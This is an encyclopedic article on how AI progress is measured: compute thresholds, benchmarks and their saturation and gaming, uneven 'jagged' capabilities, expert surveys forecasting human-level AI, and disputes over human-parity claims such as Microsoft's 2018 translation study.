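# Human-parity milestones and other measures of AI progress

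## What measures of AI progress are for and how they differ

Researchers, companies and governments use measures of AI progress to track how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become. Some measure what goes into a system, such as the amount of computation used to train it. Others measure what the system can do, such as its exam scores, the length of the jobs it can finish, or the wages people would earn for the same work. The most familiar standard of comparison is human performance, and much of the forecasting in the field is about when AI will match people. The measures have no common unit, and two sound ones can give opposite impressions of the same system.

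Strictly, a *measure* is a quantity that people track, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A *milestone* is an event that has either happened or not, such as the arrival of human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across all or nearly all tasks. A *threshold* is a value or ability at which a rule, safeguard or duty begins to apply. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The terms blur easily because a model's crossing a chosen value of a measure can be treated as a milestone, and the same value becomes a threshold if a duty is attached to it. Choosing the value is a separate judgement from choosing the measure, so the value can be badly chosen even when the measure is sound.

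### Forecasts, rules and public information

Forecasters want a curve they can extend, so they favour quantities with a long and steady record. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) rated trends in compute as a highly robust signal and predictions of a particular year as a poor one. Language models drafted this review for the research organisation RAND, and staff checked it. The ratings cover how consistent and independent a signal is, not whether it has predicted anything correctly. Nobody can yet score forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, because it has not arrived.

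A law or company policy that imposes duties on only some models needs a measure that the developer can calculate before release and an outsider can check. The measure also has to remain reliable when a company wants its model to fall on the other side of the threshold.

Measures of AI progress also tell people how capable AI currently is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts wrote to inform governments, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench policies that do not work, while officials who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A measure used for this purpose has to mean something to people outside the field, which is a large part of the appeal of comparisons with humans. For example, "passes the medical licensing exam" is easier for most people to understand than a figure for prediction error.

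One measure often serves several of these purposes. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), scores on the test became standard in announcements of new models, and the company also tracked and forecast the same abilities as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped using the test.

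### From inputs to effects

Most measures sit somewhere along one chain: training compute, pretraining loss, test results, work done in practice, effects on the world.

Compute comes first because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates it for one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the total. Historically, most of those operations have gone into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls regularly as compute increases, and lower loss tends to go with greater ability, which is why a count of operations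 carries any information about risk.

Pretraining compute has become less closely correlated with capability, because a growing part of what makes a model capable comes after pretraining. Developers refine a pretrained model, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Heim and Koessler put the benefit of such refinements at up to the equivalent of five to twenty times more training compute. They left refinement out of their compute count, partly because fine-tuning then usually took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that by the end of 2025, gains were coming increasingly from refinement and from extra computation when a model is used.

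Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A benchmark is saturated when it has become so easy that its scores no longer separate the best systems. When MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43%, against roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, as Sarma and colleagues recount. Far harder tests have also become saturated. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the research group Epoch AI declared the set saturated, according to the Chinese outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

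High scores do not guarantee useful work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-release tests often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness because they leave out the complications of real tasks. The report calls this the "evaluation gap". Useful work may also take a long time to affect the economy. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity, though they add that software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months). Given such delays, a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour before 2045 may both be right. AGI is a contested name for AI about as general and capable as a person.

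Compute comes early in the chain and is easy to count, but Heim and Koessler themselves regard it as a crude proxy for ability and a cruder one for risk. People care about effects on the world, but those come last.

### Human and non-human measures

Measures of AI progress differ in how directly they compare AI with people. Some measures don't test whether AI has equalled people but still use units based on human work or performance. A time horizon is the length of task that a system can complete, measured in hours of human working time. Economic value is measured in human wages. Uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it, count human successes.

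Even a test with no human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same test, depends on what people can do. Burnham, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, presents 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. The problems were selected because nobody had solved them, which is also why they have no human baseline. Only compute and loss make no reference to human performance, and even loss mostly measures how well a model predicts what people wrote.

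Measures of AI progress use comparisons with humans in different ways. Human hours can serve simply as a unit, just as engineers rate a motor in horsepower without implying that it resembles a horse. Human parity means performing as well as a stated group of people on a stated test. Treating parity as a finishing line makes a much stronger claim, that something important changes when AI performance equals that of the group.

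### The uneven profile

The abilities of AI systems do not rise together. A system may be far above people at some tasks and far below them at others, a pattern researchers often call jaggedness.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure jaggedness. For each task, the method subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which puts it 1.02 standard deviations below. The jaggedness index is the spread of these results.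 It falls from 1.50 to 0.91 with the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, whose visual reasoning had caught up. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are only an illustration. The method also caps each result, for instance at three standard deviations, so a skill vastly beyond human reach can look the same as one at the top of the human range, which is a drawback for anyone worried about extreme abilities.

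A hypothetical example shows how uneven skills affect the idea of parity. An AI is scored on five skills, with human level set at 100 on each, and every score doubles each year, an assumption made only to produce dates.

| Skill | Score now | Reaches human level | Score on the day of full parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 300 | 1.6 years ago | 1,500 |
| Writing code | 150 | 0.6 years ago | 750 |
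| Mathematics | 110 | 0.1 years ago | 550 |
| Planning long projects | 60 | in 0.7 years | 300 |
| Handling objects | 20 | in 2.3 years | 100 |

The system's average score is 128, which is above human level, but its worst skill is only a fifth of the way there. People who judge AI by its best performance and people who judge it by its worst can both have their facts right, but Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that they form different views of how good it is and how fast it is improving.

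Handling objects is the last of the five skills to reach human level, so it sets the date of parity. A danger that needs only human-level recall and coding would have arrived seven months ago, nearly three years before parity. One that also needs human-level handling of objects would arrive with parity, and one that needs better-than-human handling would arrive later. On the day of parity, the system is at fifteen times human level in recall (last column), so "human-level" describes it poorly.

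People disagree about how long the abilities of real AI systems will stay uneven. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner argues that the unevenness may well last. Reinforcement learning works best where answers can be checked reliably, which favours mathematics and code over business strategy. A model can take in a codebase as text, but working in a university finance office involves dealing with outdated guidance and knowing whom to call. Hostile settings and physical work also hold AI back. Others expect AI to fix its own weaknesses once it can automate AI research. Toner accepts that they may be right, but argues that the order in which abilities arrive still matters a great deal in the meantime.

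### Danger before parity, or apart from it

Any measure of AI progress can usefully be tested against three risk-relevant transitions, which are changes in what AI can do that alter the chance or scale of serious harm. In these transitions, AI becomes able to give novices real help with biological weapons, hack at a professional level or above, or speed up AI research. None of these requires AI to match people at everything. The short online essay *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* makes this point by asking whether a dangerous AI would have to be a great composer or art historian.

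Sarma and colleagues write that "dangerous capabilities may precede AGI under any definition," and the events of 2025 fit that claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several companies released models with additional safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. The report also lists counting the objects in an image among the tasks that leading systems still found hard.

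An AI system's weakest skills can limit how dangerous it is, but that doesn't show that they must reach human level before it becomes dangerous. Planning a biological attack or working through a computer break-in takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, and Morris and colleagues think that a model with weak general abilities is unlikely to have much effect, however strong its best skills are. If weak skills hold most dangers back, general ability is a better guide than the table suggests. But a person can supply a skill the AI lacks, as when a novice who wants a weapon does the physical work. The system may also get the same result in another way, as chess programs beat grandmasters by searching vast numbers of positions, without anything like their judgement. Morris and colleagues themselves allow that a system with some very strong skills and middling general ability could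 transform society long before AGI.

The danger an AI system poses can also be independent of whether it matches human performance. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AGI and recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes its successors much better, could each arrive long before the other. The essay also separates capability, what a system can do, from power, what its surroundings let it do, and denies that any level of capability marks a point of no return. This argument challenges thresholds for dangerous abilities as much as it challenges AGI as a milestone. It seems strongest for accidents and loss of control, where the people running a system can limit its access, and weaker for deliberate misuse, where the person giving the system access wants to cause harm.

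### How to judge a measure

The first criterion is advance warning, meaning that the measure moves early enough before the transition for someone to act. Records of how people use AI tend to fail here, because people can use an ability only once a model has it. For security, the relevant moment is even earlier, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a worry as soon as it exists, whether or not it is on sale, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

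A measure is valid if it tracks the thing it stands for. Much of the field is weak on validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half either used a contested definition of what they were testing or did not define it, and nearly half gave no argument or evidence that they tested it.

Comparability means that a score can be judged against scores from other developers and other years. Developers often report scores obtained with their own ways of prompting the model, and outside testers frequently get substantially lower ones. Comparisons across years also stop being useful once a benchmark saturates. A capability index, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, is meant to address saturation by combining many benchmarks into one scale, so that progress can still be tracked after a single benchmark saturates.

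Resistance to gaming is the hardest quality for a measure to keep. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) explains how this happens with benchmarks. A score is informative only while it tracks the underlying ability, and training on the test items, selective reporting or tuning to the raters' tastes can all raise the score without improving the ability. For example, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the model it released.

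SWE-bench Verified became unreliable because many of its tests were faulty and its problems and solutions had leaked into training data. Over six months the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of those problems, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A near-perfect score would therefore have been a reason to suspect that a model had seen the solutions in training.

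Measures that are easier to use in a rule tend to be less valid. Heim and Koessler want a quantity that tracks risk, costs little to calculate, is available before deployment, resists evasion and can be checked by outsiders. Compute does well on most of these criteria, while direct tests of ability track risk more closely but are much harder to carry out. They therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and would generally base the choice of safeguards on that closer look.

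## Forecasts of the date of human-level AI

The best-known forecasts of human-level AI come from a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016 and has repeated several times. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report on the October 2023 round, to their knowledge the largest survey of AI researchers. They contacted people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year and offered them $50 for about 15 minutes' work. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The share of industry researchers among respondents was only 61% of their share among non-respondents. This could matter because companies build the most capable systems, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that uneven participation affected the results much.

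Each respondent estimated when human-level AI would arrive under one of two definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and require only that automation be feasible, not that anyone adopt it. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116.

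People often call these years medians, but they are points on an averaged curve. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs, so that Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that the milestone arrives by year t. They then averaged the n curves,

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and reported the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. If one respondent puts the chance by 2047 at 95% and another puts it at 5%, the average is 50%, though neither of them thinks it a toss-up. Real disagreement was nearly that wide. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers under both definitions and found that the middle half of respondents gave anything from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

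### Why similar questions gave answers 70 years apart

In all three rounds that Grace and colleagues compare, the forecast date for occupations was far later than the date for tasks. It should be about the same or earlier, because an occupation is mostly a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left.

| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
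|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation automatable | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 77 | 104 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who expected wars or bans might therefore have given later dates for occupations, though they would have had to expect a great deal of disruption to add 70 years. The question about all occupations also followed questions about four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and a request to name a job likely to be among the last automated, which may have made respondents think of jobs that are hard to automate. In the preprint of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest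 that people may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or that they may have thought about adoption despite being instructed not to.

The forecasts for individual jobs suggest that asking about even a single job, rather than tasks, produces later dates. The 50% dates for surgeons and AI researchers both fell after 2047, the year by which respondents expected machines to be able to do every task in those jobs.

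Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* offers a simpler explanation, that most respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot. It compares the survey to a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". Another result of the survey supports this explanation. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give high-level machine intelligence a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

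Adamczewski's pooled forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling stops people from choosing whichever date suits them, though it does not remove the inconsistency. Adamczewski also found evidence that the forecast for tasks had received far more coverage than the one for occupations, so most people who heard about the survey probably heard only the earlier date.

Both dates also moved between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. The 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave similar answers to the rest, so the wider sample does not explain the change. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime. The large number of respondents makes the survey a precise measure of what researchers thought in October 2023, but it is a much less precise guide to when the milestone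 will arrive, because one eventful year can move the forecast by 13 years.

### Forecasts of narrower tasks against actual dates

Nobody can score the 2047 forecast yet, but AI Impacts also asked about narrower tasks (32 in both 2016 and 2022, and 39 in 2023), and AI has since achieved some of them. Alexander compared the first two sets of forecasts with events in 2023. Each of his tables lists the following nine tasks as achieved by then.

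| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
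| Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain a machine's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

The dates of achievement are judgement calls, and Alexander's tables disagree about two more tasks, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video.

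The 2016 forecasts did well on this test. By Alexander's count, respondents were too early on six tasks and too late on six, and only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been nearly sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that respondents had expected nine milestones by early 2023 and that ten had happened. He gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and somebody who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. Respondents were therefore close on the number of milestones, but only a little better than somebody answering 50% every time at predicting which ones AI would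 reach.

The 2022 forecasts did much worse. All nine tasks were achieved earlier than respondents expected, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being achieved so early. The count of nine somewhat overstates the failure, because the earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so any task achieved by 2023 counted as early. Some of the tasks had already been achieved before the survey, which is stronger evidence that the forecasts were poor. A poker program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet respondents in 2022 expected that ability in 2027. AI Impacts had kept such items so that the two surveys would match, and some respondents may have assumed that an item still on the list must be harder than it looked. That would not explain the errors on the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed,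 which respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that people base forecasts on how hard a task feels, so a moderately hard task seems five or ten years away whenever they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved back by three years. This is about halfway between no change, which would mean people were predicting a fixed date, and a six-year change, which would mean they were predicting a fixed number of years from the present. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts were accurate partly by luck, because the moderately hard tasks happened to take about as long as people assume such tasks will take.

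### Mathematics

Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, had the latest forecast date. The 50% date was 27 years away, or about 2050, according to the preprint. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers, some 24 years before that date.

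Whether the proof strictly meets the survey's description depends on how much people contributed. The AI had to take a list of such problems and solve one "without more input from humans", so an AI-assisted proof might not qualify. But the survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it chose to, even if no laboratory had yet done so. It would be odd to claim that the task is still decades away. A 50% date of 2050 leaves some chance of a much earlier arrival, so this one result cannot refute the forecast, but the forecast was still off by a very large margin on the task that respondents thought would take longest.

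The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the set of research-level problems that Epoch AI declared saturated, rose from about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025 to 97.6%, achieved by GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The closest task in the survey was to prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, which the forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do by about 2045. That task was harder in one respect, because the AI had to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and to do so routinely. The near-perfect score on set problems makes 2045 look very late, although it does not show that AI had already completed the survey's task.

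### Newer forecasts and their definitions

AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon". Other groups have published forecasts since, mostly for somewhat different events.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and wrote out their reasons, so the panel is less open to the complaint that people invented their answers on the spot. In April and May 2026 the institute asked about AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on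 at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half the panel agrees that it exists.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a conditional date of 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance of no AGI this century, the experts' overall 50% date is the year in which their conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). That forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the overall date is probably in the late 2050s.

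The panel's forecasts of nearer events have already proved too slow in at least two cases. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. However, the problems change over time, and later sets may be harder. Experts also expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a model had reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

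Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy, has two popular questions on general AI. In Alexander's summary, the easier one requires an AI that can pass the SAT (an American college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires an AI that can answer questions in every subject at an expert level, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also require the AI to explain its choices and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. Grace and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

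AI has progressed faster on some of the criteria than on others. Language models were close to expert scores on broad tests of knowledge by 2023, whereas the Lego set criterion requires a robot. Since one system must meet every criterion, the date now depends heavily on robotics and on the details of the Turing test. A forecaster could therefore change their forecast by years without changing their mind about how capable AI is at most intellectual work.

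*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, reports a much earlier date. Participants in the project's 2025 forecasting survey had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That is 20 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's date, even though the Institute's definition is less demanding and allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks. Evidently the choice of forecasters can affect the date more than the definition does.

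| Forecast | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation automatable | 2116 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | General AI that passes a set of tests | 2031 |
| AI Futures Project survey, 2025 | Better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | Better than top professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks | 2050, if before 2100 |

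The AI Futures Project also forecasts narrower milestones. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do the job of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job of AI research. These milestones are more useful than human parity for judging risk, because they mark when AI might greatly speed up its own development.

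AI abilities may also be arriving more slowly than the best-known scenario implied. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability in the original scenario with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The scenario's figures were 111 and 114 times the companies' figures. Part of the difference must come from the kind of task, since the scenario built on tests with clear right answers and the companies measured messy everyday research. Naam adds that the group behind the scenario still expects an explosive takeoff fairly soon, according to its recent updates. If the criticism is even partly right, forecasters have erred in both directions, with surveyed researchers predicting progress that was too slow on narrow tasks and the scenario predicting progress that was too fast on real work.

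### What the forecasts are good for

AI Impacts has kept the wording of its main questions nearly constant since 2016, so a change in the answers reflects a change in opinion. Few other measures of AI progress have stayed the same for that long, because benchmarks saturate and developers move on to new ones. The questions also concern something people care about, rather than an easily scored substitute. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* argues that AI systems tend to do well on such substitutes long before they have the ability the substitutes stand for. GPT-4, for example, passed the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliable reasoning that a practising lawyer needs. Developers cannot train a model narrowly for a milestone that covers every task people do.

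Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are not expert forecasters, but argue that researchers know the technology well and that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging works when errors cancel out, but in 2022 the 700 respondents mostly erred in the same direction, expecting slower progress than occurred, so their average was also too slow.

Answers to the repeated question also gave little warning. Although GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The big shift in the forecast came after ChatGPT, when the public had also noticed AI's progress. The survey is an excellent record of what researchers believe, but in this case their beliefs changed mostly after the advances had happened.

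A good short-term record does not show whose long-term forecast to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. Much of their disagreement is about what will follow from better test scores, which correct predictions of the scores do not settle.

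In 2023 AI Impacts added several tasks close to hacking and AI research to its survey, such as finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software, fine-tuning a language model without help, and replicating a machine-learning paper. These tasks got little attention but may be the most useful part of the survey for judging risk. Respondents gave fine-tuning at least even odds by 2028 and put the 50% date for replicating a paper at about 2035, so they expected AI to be doing parts of AI research long before 2047.

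## Tests that declare AI equal to people

No AI system has matched people at everything, but researchers have announced human parity on many single tests. Outsiders most closely examined Microsoft's March 2018 announcement that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Within months, two academic groups repeated the comparison with stricter methods and found much less evidence of parity.

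### The 2018 translation dispute

For *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues hired bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Each worker saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The team defined parity as no significant difference between the machine's scores and those of a human translation. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and a professional translation commissioned for the study averaged 68.5.

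Even this result depended on which human translations were used. The test came with an older set that contained known errors and averaged only 62.1, nearly seven points below the same system. Finding no significant difference is also weaker than showing that two things are equal, because a study with very few ratings would rarely find a difference between any two translations. Microsoft had collected at least 1,827 ratings per system, so having too few ratings was not the main weakness.

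In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk suspected that the weakness came from judging sentences in isolation. They showed machine and professional translations side by side to professional translators with at least three years' experience and asked which was better. Some judged accuracy against the Chinese text, and others judged only which version was better English. The translators judged both single sentences and whole news articles.

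| Question | Text shown | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more accurate? | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Which is more accurate? | Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Which is better English? | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Which is better English? | Whole articles | 22% | 28% | 50% |

The machine's lead in the first row was too small to be significant, which agrees with Microsoft's finding. In the other three rows, the translators significantly preferred the human version. The system translated each sentence separately, so it made mistakes that only a reader of the whole article could notice. In one article, the professional called an app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

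Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a problem with the test's text. Half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences had been translated from English. Translated prose tends to be simpler than original prose, and the vocabulary of the sentences originally written in Chinese was 13% more varied. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers ranked the competing translations, and each translation's rating reflected how often it beat the others. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation rated 1.94 and the machine translation 1.20. On text originally written in English, the machine translation rated 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but the difference was not statistically significant.

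The professionals saw a gap of 1.05 points on the Chinese originals, while the researchers saw a gap of only 0.38, which was not significant. Toral and colleagues also reanalyzed Microsoft's own ratings using only the sentences originally written in Chinese. The human translation then scored significantly higher, even though the judges were the same crowd workers and had seen the same isolated sentences.

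The two groups later combined their work. For *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) bought a second professional translation from a different company. A team member who did not know which translation was which checked 150 sentences in each version. There was at least one error in 81 sentences of the first professional translation, 103 of the second and 118 of the machine translation. The machine translation had significantly more sentences with errors than the first professional translation, but not significantly more than the second, although it contained more kinds of error than either.

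These re-tests were small, with at most five raters per experiment and one pair of languages, but a larger one had a similar result. At the field's main annual evaluation in 2018, an English-to-Czech system outscored a human translation. A year later, the organisers used only original texts and let raters see the surrounding document, and the same system scored significantly below the human translation. However, *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-tested claims from 2019 in a similar way and still found parity for English to German.

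### Which people, and how they took the test

A parity claim can depend heavily on which people the AI is compared with. In a hypothetical test of two-choice questions, a model answers 85% correctly, while crowd workers average 80% and specialists average 92%. Headlines that AI beats people and that it falls short of them could both be accurate.

| Human comparison | Human score | The model's 85% is |
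|---|---|---|
| Average crowd worker | 80% | 5 points above |
| Average specialist | 92% | 7 points below |
| Majority vote of five crowd workers | 94% | 9 points below |

The last row uses the same crowd workers as the first. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least three out of five will be right on 94% of questions. If the crowd workers answered only 100 questions, their 80% score has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the model's lead over them might be luck.

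Which people an AI should be compared with depends on the decision being made. An employer thinking of replacing specialists needs the specialists' score, and perhaps the best specialist's. For assessing the risk that AI helps novices do something dangerous, what novices can do unaided matters more, and expert baselines, such as those in virology tests, don't measure that.

### Superhuman scores on language tests

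SuperGLUE is a set of ten language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. By early 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa model averaged 90.3 on it, against 89.8 for people, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where such human scores came from. The models answered every question in the test, but on most tasks people answered a sample of 100, which on one task was 3% of the total. Most of the human scores came from majority votes, but on one task the creators averaged individuals' scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour where the creators reported it. They did not report it for a reading task on which people got 18% of the answers wrong.

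Some of the official answers were also wrong. One question asked what causes changes in an object's motion, and the answer key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A model can learn such quirks from training examples, while a person who answers sensibly loses the point. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence either that language models were superhuman or that people were still better.

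ChatGPT, which had no special training for the SuperGLUE tasks it took, did much worse than the specialised systems. When choosing the more plausible of two alternatives, it scored 58, against about 99 for the best specialised systems and 100 for people. Models passed people on SuperGLUE in 2021, but ChatGPT, a far more general system, would then have ranked well below both. The date of parity on this test was therefore a poor guide to when AI would become widely useful.

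In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues checked the answer keys of nine tests of social, moral and common-sense judgement by giving 30 questions from each to a pool of 117 people. On average, people's answers matched the key only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they matched it 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants rated each option on a slider instead of picking one, which may have affected the match. Still, a model that matched such a key 90% of the time would look superhuman even though it had mainly learned to predict the test creators' opinions.

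Similar faults are widespread. In 2025, Wei, Paskov and others reviewed human baselines in AI evaluation. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites that review for "pervasive methodological pitfalls", including small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

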